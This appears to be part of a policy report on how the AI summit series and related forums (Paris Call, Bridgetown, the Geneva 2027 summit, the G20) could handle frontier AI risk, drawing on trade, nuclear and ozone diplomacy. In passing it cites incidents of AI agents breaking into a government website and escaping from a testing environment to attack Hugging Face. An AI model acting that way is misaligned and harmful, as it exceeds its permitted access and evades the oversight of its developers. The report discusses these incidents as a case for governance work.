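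Funding for AI capacity-building is uncertain. Guterres proposed a fund with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the hosts named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The newspaper also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to work toward the one-year deadline.

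The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems. The Council was debating conflict resolution and new technology, and he also spoke about autonomous weapons and AI-driven falsehoods, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Council had held its first meeting on frontier safety two months earlier, but in this debate frontier risk was again one of several subjects.

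Reports of who signed the two calls differ mostly because more leaders signed over time. But for the Paris Call, Stanciuc listed six states and ten companies on 10 November, while the Dutch government listed nine of each on the same day. The Dutch list included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, which Stanciuc's did not, and left out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

| Date in 2026 | Text | Main content on frontier risk | Signatories on given dates | Notable absences |
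|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | G7 growth statement | Finance and cyber officials to discuss risks | G7 leaders; Egypt, Kenya and South Korea in support | China, which is not a G7 member |
| 21 September | Call for Control | Testing before release; incident reports; a possible institution | 20 countries and the European Commission (21 September); 32 and the Commission (20 November) | United States, China |
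| 25 September | US-Chinese agreement | Dialogue; channel for incidents | Two countries | All others |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Common evaluation; shutdown mechanisms; early warning | Nine states and nine companies (10 November); 17 and ten (20 November); 18 and 11 (23 November) | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| 23 November | Bridgetown Call to Action | Support for human control, with investment in capacity | The hosts issued it; no list of supporters | No known American or Chinese commitment |

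### Whether events or agendas moved governments

The best-known measure of the change is a UN count of leaders who raised AI at the General Assembly. Gill said on 20 November that 135 had done so that year, compared with three in 2017. The Center on International Cooperation cites an earlier UN count, in which AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in 2026 and five delegations had raised it four years earlier. The small difference between 135 and 128 may only reflect a later update.

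Both figures count mentions of AI, not of frontier risk. A president who asked for cheaper chips adds as much to the total as one who warned about engineered viruses. The baselines are also too old to show when the change happened, since the 2017 and 2022 assemblies both took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the increase could have happened by 2024, while frontier risk was disappearing from the summit declarations. The count does show that leaders now talk about AI far more than they used to, so they can spend more time on frontier risk without spending less on farming or jobs.

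The timing is better evidence about causes. Governments wrote no joint text devoted to frontier risk between the New Delhi summit and July. The first appeared at the General Assembly about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and it cited incidents of that kind as a reason for acting. The General Assembly has the broadest agenda in world politics, so if breadth alone kept frontier risk off agendas, we would least expect the issue to return there.

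France's two meetings, one broad and one narrow, suggest that its leaders chose each meeting's breadth to suit their priorities at the time. In 2025 they wanted investment, and by late 2026 they were worried about the summer's events. If so, governments' priorities largely determine a meeting's agenda.

Agendas may still matter. Once governments had decided to act, the meetings devoted to frontier AI produced the more specific texts. The Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris Call each deal with one subject in some detail. Evian, which also covered wars and minerals, produced one paragraph about finance and cybersecurity, and Bridgetown's firmest request was for investment in capacity. Events seem to have determined whether governments took up frontier risk, and the format may have affected how much they agreed on. The sample is tiny, though, and hosts who already want a detailed text will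 tend to choose a narrow format.

Governments also took up frontier risk outside the AI summits, using the margins of the General Assembly, the Security Council, a video meeting at the Élysée Palace and a special summit in Barbados. They may have done so because no AI summit was due until June 2027 and they did not want to wait nine months, rather than because the summits had become useless for frontier risk.

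The new texts also suggest that countries outside the rich world will sign up to work on frontier risk. Kenya and South Africa were among the first to sign the Finnish-Norwegian call, Sierra Leone had signed the Paris Call by 10 November, and Barbados co-hosted a summit on safety. None of these countries builds frontier models. Their support may have depended on what else was in the texts, since the Finnish-Norwegian call includes a promise not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. Other treaties provide a longer record of whether offers of access win support for safety.

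### Whether a narrower series would have been better prepared

Events brought frontier risk back to the agenda only after some harm had occurred, although Anthropic and OpenAI had given their warnings a week before the New Delhi summit. If the summits had kept their original focus, participants might have used the time before July to prepare.

The clearest loss is the work on thresholds. If ministers had kept to the date they set in Seoul, governments would have had 17 months to test and revise shared thresholds before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody has set those thresholds yet, though the signatories of September 2026 asked for an institution that could respond when models cross them.

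OpenAI's agent entered the Australian website in June, but the public didn't hear about it until late September. If developers had been required to report such a breach within days, other organisations could have checked their defences before July. But OpenAI would have had to notice the breach first. In the Hugging Face case, the victim raised the alarm rather than the developer, so a reporting rule would have achieved less without better monitoring.

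Governments might also have prepared for the wrong thing. Much of the discussion since 2023 has concerned testing models before public release, and the first request in the Finnish-Norwegian call is still for mandatory testing before release. But the July attack began in a testing environment, and mandatory testing does nothing about a model that escapes during the test. The Paris Call comes closer to addressing this, because its shutdown promise covers training and internal use. Perhaps a narrow summit series would have produced such a promise earlier, since delegates at Bletchley had already discussed loss of control, but it may have taken an actual escape to prompt one.

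A summit series limited to frontier risk would have faced the same American government. Washington might have ignored a safety summit in New Delhi, and the competition that led four developers to loosen their promises to pause would have continued. A smaller group of governments could still have agreed on what counts as an incident, since 20 were willing to sign a text on frontier risk without the United States in September. It is less clear that they would have been willing in 2025, when the main evidence was expert warnings. A summit on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone may struggle to attract ministers.

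A narrower series would probably have made governments somewhat better at recognising and reporting the incidents of 2026. It would have done much less to prevent them, because prevention depended mainly on the companies and the US government.

The broad summits did not leave countries well prepared either. Citing the World Bank, Gill said in November that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The wider agenda was supposed to be strong on helping poorer countries cope with AI, but after the Paris and New Delhi summits most low-income countries would still have had no such team to call if an escaped agent had hit them.

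## Whether broad agendas help or hinder agreement: lessons from other fields

In autumn 2026 Kenya, South Africa and Barbados backed texts on frontier risk that also mentioned access to AI or help with building capacity. Diplomats have combined subjects in this way for decades, with mixed results. One large trade package opened farm markets that governments had long protected, but talks on the next one failed.

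### How two refusals can become one agreement

Issue linkage means negotiating separate subjects together so that each party gains something it wants. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes countries forcing themselves to negotiate two issues jointly, such as the environment and a related economic question.

Suppose country A builds frontier models and country B only buys them. A wants each country to report AI incidents to the other within days. B would lose slightly from this, because it would have to hire staff and admit embarrassing failures. B wants cheap computing power, which A would have to subsidise. Each number is the value a country places on a deal.

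| Deal | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | +4 | −1 |
| Cheap computing power for B | −2 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

Suppose country B would refuse one deal on its own and country A would refuse another, but both would accept the two together. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, argued that linking issues could produce more agreements of this kind. They also thought that most well-known proposals for linkage came from governments trying to use their power over one issue to get their way on another.

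Now suppose A also asks B to open its market to A's cloud companies. A would gain 1 from this and B would lose 3. A's total rises to 3 and B's falls to −1, so B rejects the whole package, including the incident reporting it had been willing to accept. Adding a third country that loses overall would have the same effect. Sebenius pointed out in *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983) that negotiators can remove issues and parties as well as add them.

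A longer agenda makes a veto more likely. If each subject had an independent 5% chance of including something that one government could not accept, an agenda of seven subjects would avoid a veto about 70% of the time, and an agenda of twenty about 36% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because governments may accept a loss on one subject in return for a gain on another, though finding those trades takes time.

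A could also pay B. If A gave B money worth 2 for accepting the reporting rules, A would end up with +2 and B with +1, and the two countries would not have to negotiate over computing power. This is a side payment, and it keeps the negotiation narrow. A could even give B computing power instead of money, as long as both treated it as compensation for accepting the reporting rules and did not try to settle who should have computing power in general.

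A wide agenda and a narrow agenda with side payments can both attract countries that care little about frontier risk, but the wide agenda gives them many more subjects to disagree about.

### What linkage did for farm trade

The best statistical evidence for linkage comes from farming, where governments are unusually reluctant to give way. Christina Davis's *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001) examines 267 negotiations between 1970 and 1999 in which the United States asked Japan or the European Union to open their farm markets. Farmers in both places were well organised, and average farm tariffs in industrial countries were still above 40% in 1998, compared with 5–10% for industrial goods.

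Davis classified each result as no, minor or major liberalisation, and graded how firmly each negotiation tied farming to other sectors. Talks about farming alone scored zero, and talks that loosely tied several sectors together scored one. The Tokyo Round of world trade talks (1973–79) scored two because governments could choose which of its ten agreements to sign. The Uruguay Round (1986–94) scored three because governments had to accept or reject it as a whole.

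Other things being equal, strong linkage made major liberalisation 70 percentage points more likely in Japan, give or take 11, and 41 points more likely in Europe. Davis attributes this to a change in who lobbied. Exporters of cars or electronics normally had no reason to argue with farmers, but they did when their own gains depended on a farm deal. When the head of the trade organisation put everything into a single draft in 1991, Japan's export association endorsed all of it and urged its government to be more flexible on farming. Japan then ended its ban on rice imports.

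A broad agenda without this all-or-nothing rule achieved much less. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) also discussed many sectors, but let countries accept agreements at their own pace. At its 1998 meeting, Japan refused even a small concession on fish, and Japanese business stayed mostly silent.

The AI summits have been much more like APEC than like the Uruguay Round. The New Delhi summit had seven themes, but no government had to accept anything on safety to gain something on computing power or skills. Davis's results therefore don't show that the wide agenda helped, though a future summit could adopt stricter rules.

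The size of the effect is less certain than the 11-point margin suggests, because Davis counted each farm product as a separate negotiation, and the Uruguay Round supplied about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones. If that round succeeded for a reason other than linkage, dozens of cases would wrongly seem to support linkage. Davis's case studies in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004) trace how the linkage changed lobbying, which makes such an alternative explanation less likely.

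Narrow talks could also work. A ruling that Japan had broken trade law raised the chance of major liberalisation by 66 percentage points, almost as much as strong linkage, although such rulings had no significant effect on Europe. Japan ended its beef quota after a dispute about farm trade alone. AI governance has no comparable court, so AI negotiators cannot currently use such rulings.

Davis also found that Japan was 42 percentage points less likely to make major changes when several countries asked for them than when the United States asked alone. Many governments calling for safety rules may similarly have less influence than one government with something to offer.

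### The Doha Round

After the Uruguay Round, governments tried a similar package in the Doha Round, which began in November 2001 and covered about 20 subjects, according to the World Trade Organization's *The Doha Round texts and related documents* (2014). Ministers promised to put developing countries' needs, including technical assistance and capacity-building, at the centre of the talks. Almost every item was subject to the rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" (WTO, *The Doha Round in brief*).

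Members soon blocked some of the added subjects. Ministers at Cancún in 2003 could not reach consensus on four of them (investment, competition policy, government purchasing and customs procedures), according to the Third World Network, an advocacy group. In Nairobi in 2015, ministers could not even agree that the round should continue. Their declaration, as quoted by Fefer, an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, recorded that many members reaffirmed the Doha mandate and others did not.

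Wolfe (2015) argues in *First Diagnose, Then Treat* that changes in commodity prices and trade flows fatally undermined the Doha Round. He gives little weight to the number of subjects or the all-or-nothing rule, though he accepts that poor design of the negotiations did some harm. The Uruguay Round supports his view, because it succeeded with the same rule and a very broad agenda. Still, when a package takes many years to negotiate, conditions have more time to change before anyone signs. Even the Uruguay Round took more than seven years. An AI package on that schedule, starting after the New Delhi summit, would be ready in 2033.

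Governments made some progress by taking subjects out of the package. In 2013, having failed to agree on the larger package, they concluded a separate agreement on customs procedures, one of the four subjects on which talks had failed at Cancún. It included a side payment for developing countries, which may delay some of the new rules until they have received help to apply them.

In Nairobi, WTO members also agreed to abolish export subsidies for farm goods. The director-general called this the WTO's "most significant outcome on agriculture" in 20 years (WTO *Spotlight*, 2016). The broader talks probably helped, since negotiators had been working on those subsidies for more than a decade. Trade diplomacy later moved towards agreements among small groups of willing countries (Wilkinson, *International Affairs*).

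### Nuclear controls in return for peaceful technology

People who want to exchange AI's benefits for safety commitments most often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Klein and Patrick (2024, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026) describe its central bargain: countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accepted safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

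Peaceful nuclear technology includes more than power stations. The agency helps hospitals treat cancer with radiation, and since 1964 it has worked on farming with the UN's food organisation. One of their methods is to breed insect pests, sterilise them with radiation and release them, so that the wild insects they mate with have no young. A health or farm minister with no interest in nuclear strategy could see the value of such programmes.

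Almost every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The help with farming and medicine probably explains only a little of this success. Pakistan has received such help from the IAEA for decades without joining the NPT. Many governments also had a stronger reason to sign, which was to keep their neighbours from getting the bomb.

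The interests of the two superpowers probably mattered more to the NPT than its shared benefits did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, compares the NPT with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only when each superpower could badly hurt the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On this account, shared benefits helped win support for an agreement that the strongest countries already wanted.

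The bargain had two weaknesses that AI negotiators might repeat. The nuclear powers still have thousands of weapons, so countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons have waited more than half a century for part of what they were promised. Sharing nuclear technology also spread some of the danger. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

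Sharing a machine that treats cancer is much safer than sharing a reactor that makes plutonium. Choosing which AI to share is harder, because a general-purpose model that helps a doctor might also help someone design a weapon. Hatz adds that AI is harder to detect than nuclear material and that companies play a much larger role in developing it.

### One subject and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with a narrow problem, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Most of these chemicals were in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Velasco and colleagues attribute the protocol's success partly to this clearly defined scope, and cite it to argue that the AI summits should stay focused on the most advanced systems.

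The narrow scope alone did not bring everyone in. China and India, which expected to make many more refrigerators, at first stayed out. In 1990 governments set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They gave it $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got about ten more years to switch, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

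Every country is now a member of the Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. It is therefore good evidence for keeping the subject narrow, but also for paying reluctant countries and penalising those that refuse. Negotiators did not have to agree on general development policy to do both.

The cost of converting a refrigerator factory is easy to estimate, and a few chemical companies could sell substitute chemicals. But nobody can sell a harmless product that does everything a frontier model does. A fund could more easily cover the extra costs of particular AI safety duties, such as staffing an office that receives incident reports. If a testing centre cost $14 million, 20 of them would cost $280 million, less than a tenth of the $3 billion in initial pledges that António Guterres proposed at Bridgetown.

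### Climate talks and nuclear security summits

The UN climate talks began with the 1992 convention, and their agenda grew to include carbon markets, help with adapting to a warmer climate, and money for countries that suffer losses from it. Some of these additions brought support for the original aim. Small island states that wanted compensation also campaigned for the stricter goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

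Global emissions kept rising, but a narrower agenda might not have changed that, because fossil fuels are much harder to replace than refrigerator coolants. Governments did move one part of the climate problem, which resembled the ozone problem, to a narrower treaty. In 2016 they agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that warm the climate but don't deplete the ozone layer, under the Montreal Protocol, which already had a fund and experience with the same industries. A broad AI forum could hand over one well-defined task in the same way, if a suitable narrow body existed.

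The Nuclear Security Summits most resemble the AI summits. The four summits, held between 2010 and 2016 with about 50 countries at each, concentrated on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Leaders made promises about their own countries and faced questions about them two years later. At the first summit, Ukraine promised to give up its highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, and it shipped out the last of the material days before the second. The United States helped pay for a new research facility in Ukraine, so this too was a narrow deal with a side payment.

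The organisers of the Nuclear Security Summits mostly resisted adding subjects. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, leaders at the next summit discussed reactor safety, but mainly where it overlapped with security. The narrow agenda did not make the series last. Russia stayed away from the 2016 summit, and no leader took over when President Obama, who had started the series, left office. An AI series limited to frontier risk could also end if its main sponsor lost interest.

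### Proposals to exchange AI benefits for safety

Researchers have been proposing similar bargains for AI for several years, but the proposals differ in how firmly they tie the benefits to the rules. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft text, would have required its members to collaborate "in good-faith" to distribute the benefits of safe AI around the world. It did not specify how much poor countries would receive or when.

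Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency that would promote access to AI and monitor safeguards. It also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that such controls might work better than nuclear ones because fewer companies are involved. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A similar proposal that Hatz describes, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", would combine domestic regulation, broad sharing of benefits and restrictions on countries that stay out.

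A condition on imports is partly a threat. A country that already buys chips would gain nothing new from joining and would lose its supply if it refused, so it might see the condition as the use of power that Tollison and Willett described. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists coercion among the risks of sharing benefits, along with the spread of dangerous capabilities.

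They distinguish between sharing money, access to finished systems, and resources such as computing power. Money spreads the least danger, and access through a company's servers lets the company watch for misuse. Computing power gives the recipient more independence, which many governments want, but also more ability to build something dangerous. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest that sharing defensive tools, such as those for cybersecurity, probably carries fewer risks.

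Free open models could make some of these offers worthless. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. A government that can get a good enough model for free has little reason to accept inspections in return for one. Access also has to be reliable. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, a country that had accepted safety rules in exchange for access to the company's models would have lost that access immediately.

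The texts of autumn 2026 mention access but don't make it part of an exchange. The Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, includes a promise not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but this promise only limits how oversight should work, and it appears before the three numbered requests. The requests mention access only to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Receiving these doesn't depend on accepting a safety rule, and nobody has promised to pay for them.

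Participants at Bridgetown suggested regional chip pools, which would go further by giving countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua. Xinhua reported no safety condition for them. Such a condition might be hard to add, since Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms". But the pools would suit a modest exchange in which a region's governments could require anyone using a pool for a very large training run to test the resulting model and report incidents, while exempting uses such as a crop-advice service.

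| Agreement or proposal | Subject | What reluctant countries gained or would gain | Did this depend on accepting the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay Round | Wide | Better access to other markets | Yes |
| APEC, 1998 | Wide | Better access to other markets | No |
| NPT | Narrow | Peaceful nuclear technology | Partly; some help also reached non-members |
| Montreal Protocol | Narrow | Money, extra time and continued trade | Yes |
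| Secure Chips Agreement | Narrow | Advanced chips | Yes |
| Call for Control | Narrow | Help with evaluation | No |
| Bridgetown pools | Fairly wide | Computing power | No condition reported |

The agreements that firmly tied benefits to rules did best, whether their scope was broad or narrow. The Doha Round is an important exception, because it tied them as firmly as possible and still failed.

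### What the United States and China would want

A serious objection to all these proposals is that they offer little to the countries that would have to make the largest concessions on frontier risk. Those are the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all frontier models, and neither needs a regional pool of chips in the Caribbean. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends sharing AI resources, but as a way to attract countries that are not at the forefront of development.

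The NPT had the same limitation. It offered peaceful technology to countries that might have built a bomb, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons. An AI version might likewise discourage new developers without restraining existing ones. Dennis and colleagues mention France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies could eventually reach the frontier. An exchange of computing power for safety rules might influence them, and Canada's prime minister and the Emirati foreign minister have already signed the Call for Control. But such an exchange would not have stopped the break-ins of July 2026, which involved models from American companies.

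Rivalry between the United States and China also makes a conditional offer harder to sustain. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that this rivalry significantly influences how AI's benefits spread. If Washington offered chips only to countries with strict testing rules, Beijing could win customers by dropping the condition, and Washington could equally do the same if Beijing set the rules. The nuclear bargain depended on both superpowers wanting the same limits. The UN agency for AI that Robinson (2025) proposes, and that *The Open-Weight Paradox* also describes, would therefore start with talks between the two countries.

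Chinese organisations have at least discussed terms of this kind. The World Internet Conference proposed an international consensus on managing computing power and chips, with "equitable and controllable" access. The two governments would probably argue most about who would control that access, which the phrase does not specify.

American companies want the business of countries that buy AI, and Davis's work suggests how this might influence Washington. If companies could sell to a large group of countries only after accepting outside tests, some of them might lobby their own government to support common testing rules, as Japanese exporters lobbied for a farm deal. They might also ask Washington to threaten the buyers with tariffs. The outcome would depend on how many countries acted together and how much the companies needed their markets.

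Washington and Beijing can also link subjects in bilateral talks. They agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 as part of a package that included tariff reductions. There is no public evidence that either side gave up anything on trade to get the channel, which requires little of either government. Limits on training new models would require much more, so negotiators would probably have to secure them with concessions that the two governments want from each other, such as lower tariffs or changes to chip export controls. Adding farming or skills to the agenda would not provide those concessions.

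## Ways to organise meetings so that both subjects get attention

The United States and China can negotiate over frontier risk without a summit, but most other governments need a meeting that includes it on the programme. Organisers can provide one in at least four ways without dropping farming, jobs and public services.

| Design | Who attends | Who sets the agenda | What protects time for frontier risk | What can go wrong |
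|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tracks in one summit | A core group for frontier AI; many more countries for the rest | The core group for its own track; the host for the other | A separate room and agenda | Excluded countries object; leaders attend only the more attractive track |
| Separate forums | A small group for frontier AI; all UN members for the rest | Each forum's members | The small group has no other subject | Countries that bear the risk have no say |
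| One broad forum with a fixed safety item | Everyone the host invites | The host, apart from the fixed item | A rule that binds every host | The item becomes a ritual |
| Technical bodies between summits | Scientists and officials | The bodies and the governments that fund them | Full-time staff | Nobody present can commit a government |

### Two tracks in one summit

Velasco and colleagues gave the most detailed version of the two-track design in the Oxford memo that warned against losing the summits' focus. Their core track would cover the most capable AI systems, including risks that cross borders and how far national rules should converge. A country could qualify for this track through its AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its concentration of experts or its work on regulation. The memo listed 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany,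 India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Leading companies would also take part, perhaps as observers.

The second track would include many more countries and cover AI in the public interest and AI's effects on society. The host would choose its topics. The memo advised governments to concentrate on the core track if they wanted to sign a political declaration.

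Other parts of the proposal would keep work going from one host to the next. Core members would bid to host and vote on the bids two years ahead, and the summit would move between regions. The previous, current and next hosts would form a steering group and plan several years together. A small team would stay on from one summit to the next, and each host would add its own staff. Between the annual summits, ministers and experts from the core group would meet to review the science and check progress on earlier promises.

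The memo's plan might have saved the risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul. The continuing team would have had them on its list, and an interim meeting could have worked on a draft before Paris. But hosts keep the final say over what their summit produces, so France could still have left the thresholds out, though it would have had to explain this to South Korea and India, the other two members of its steering group.

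The core track would exclude 13 of the participants at Bletchley, including Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Switzerland. Velasco and colleagues argue that countries with fewer resources already work on AI in global institutions. That is a fair answer if a government wants to discuss access to computing power, but a poor one if a rogue agent might attack its hospitals or banks. The core members would also help choose whom to invite to the second track, giving them influence over the whole summit. Adding four rotating seats for countries that mainly use AI would bring the core group to 20, still fewer than at Bletchley.

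Leaders may also skip the core track and attend only the other one. Given a choice between announcing a data centre beside a famous chief executive and debating how quickly companies must report incidents, many presidents would send an adviser to the debate. The simplest safeguard is to schedule nothing else while the core track meets. Organisers could also make clear whom they expect each country to send, as Velasco and colleagues note that the G20 and APEC do.

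The Bridgetown summit of November 2026 put both subjects into one small meeting. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported beforehand that organisers expected about 150 people and had planned a separate roundtable on access and inclusion. But they did not plan to negotiate a text, so the summit is weak evidence about whether a core track can reach agreements while a broader discussion takes place alongside it.

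### Separate forums

Governments could instead have a small group discuss only frontier models and leave the other subjects to the UN. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's call for dedicated processes after the Paris summit is in line with this approach. Governments have already partly adopted it, since the Paris Call and the channel between Washington and Beijing both operate outside the AI summits.

A small group focused on frontier risk can write in detail, and its ministers would not expect to discuss wider topics such as crop yields. But its decisions would also affect countries outside the group. Australia, for example, builds no frontier models, yet an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites. A country outside the group might be the last to hear about such an incident.

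At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, by contrast, developing countries take part as equals and "not as observers", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Equal participation is worth less if the important discussion happens elsewhere. EJIL: Talk! found that governments said very little at the first Dialogue about preventing AI from threatening peace and security, and a separate forum would give them another reason not to discuss it there.

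The small group could reduce the problem by sending incident warnings to every government and showing its draft standards to the UN before adopting them. Velasco and colleagues similarly recommend coordinated schedules and shared information for their core track.

Choosing the members is also hard. The memo warned that a group based on the international network of safety institutes might make China feel excluded, since China did not belong to the network. Kenya did belong, but the memo's own list for the core track includes China and not Kenya, so neither group has both countries.

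### A fixed safety item and reports on old promises

The option that would change the summits least is to let each host choose its own themes but require it to hold a session on frontier risk and publish a report on what has happened to earlier promises.

The session need not be long. Giving each of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments five minutes to present its safety framework would take an hour and 40 minutes. At New Delhi, 12 of them could have presented a framework. Ministers could have used the same session to explain what had happened to their thresholds.

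Such a session could easily become a formality in which officials read out prepared statements. A vague title would make this worse, because a host could fill an hour on "safe and trusted AI" with discussion of hiring software. The rule would have to name the subjects to be discussed, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Hosts also have little interest in embarrassing their own companies. The French organisers of the Paris summit would have been reluctant to ask Mistral, in front of dozens of governments, why it had not published a framework. Someone other than the host should therefore write the report. The Partnership on AI has already said it will track the summits' promises, and a future host could put the Partnership's findings on the programme.

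However, nothing would force a host to keep the rule, and hosts have already let the Seoul thresholds drop. A fixed item would be somewhat harder to drop because its absence would be obvious when the programme came out.

### Technical bodies between summits

Safety institutes and scientific panels work on frontier risk all year, whatever a summit host prefers. Governments could leave the subject to these bodies and use the summits to discuss jobs and public services without feeling that they had neglected anything.

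In one British example, the AI Security Institute got the attention of a head of government within a day, without a summit. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it remained highly uncertain about this. The next day Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs and set out four principles for international agreement. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

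But the institute belongs to the British government, and Burnham was already preparing to lead the G20. The international network of institutes has no equivalent leader to write to. Technical bodies also cannot settle the most important questions alone. Scientists can estimate how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but elected governments have to decide how much extra risk their citizens should bear.

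Technical work is very good preparation for a political meeting but a weak substitute for one. Its results need to reach ministers who have a deadline to decide.

### What Switzerland has announced for Geneva

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN.

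The second priority could cover frontier risk, but the word "use" leaves some doubt. It describes a hospital using a model unsafely, but may not describe the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a testing environment before anyone outside OpenAI was meant to use the agents involved. The Swiss government confirmed the two priorities on 12 August, after that attack, without adding anything specific about frontier models. BAKOM says the framework should stay open to new developments in the field, so Gianotti has room to address them.

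Other Swiss statements suggest a broad agenda. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, said that Switzerland would emphasise everyone's participation in AI, including that of developing countries (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). Officials told ThePrint that the summit would highlight international law and fundamental rights (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026). The New Delhi declaration mentioned neither human rights nor the risks of frontier models, so Geneva may well restore only human rights.

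Rösti wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). His plan resembles the memo's proposal that successive hosts plan together. The memo also recommended neutral hosts, to make it easier for the major AI powers to attend. Switzerland is neutral, but it could not have bid under the memo's rules because it was not on the list for the core track.

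Rösti also wants as little regulation as possible and would let companies set many of their own standards, so Switzerland is unlikely to push for binding limits. But his position is compatible with a session on old promises, since a government that trusts companies to regulate themselves has good reason to ask whether they have.

The summit will run back-to-back with the ITU's AI for Good meeting at the same venue, NDTV reported. The themes of AI for Good's 2026 edition included food and agriculture, health, education and the future of work, according to ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026). Switzerland therefore has an option that earlier hosts did not have, which is to leave most demonstrations of useful AI to AI for Good and spend much of its own two days on frontier risk. Delegations would need only one trip to attend both.

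The same arrangement could also make matters worse. Ministers might come for the robots and medical tools and leave officials to discuss dangerous models.

Switzerland is also approving events in the months before the summit, under the name Road to Geneva. According to C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), one was a November conference near Lausanne on countries' dependence on American and Chinese AI. BAKOM says the series will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Without waiting for Switzerland to redesign the summit, a few governments could use the series to hold the kind of interim meeting that Velasco and colleagues proposed, for example to draft thresholds by the spring.

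As things stand in early December 2026, Geneva looks most like one broad forum, but without the fixed safety item.

### New York in May and Manchester in November

The second UN Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, will be another chance to discuss frontier risk, a month before the Geneva meeting. The Center on International Cooperation suggests in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the Dialogue's new co-chairs could use the UN scientific panel's work to guide the consultations and the meeting's structure. The panel's central warning in July was about weak safeguards, so this would make frontier risk harder to avoid than it was at the first Dialogue.

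Britain has made the most specific plans. It will lead the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
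- AI serves the public, including in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The leaders' summit in Manchester is scheduled for 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

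This would combine two of the designs, with a technical body drafting the standards and a broad forum giving them a prominent place. The G20 includes 12 of the memo's 16 suggested core members, as well as Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union, so it is more representative than the core track would be. The United States and China are both members.

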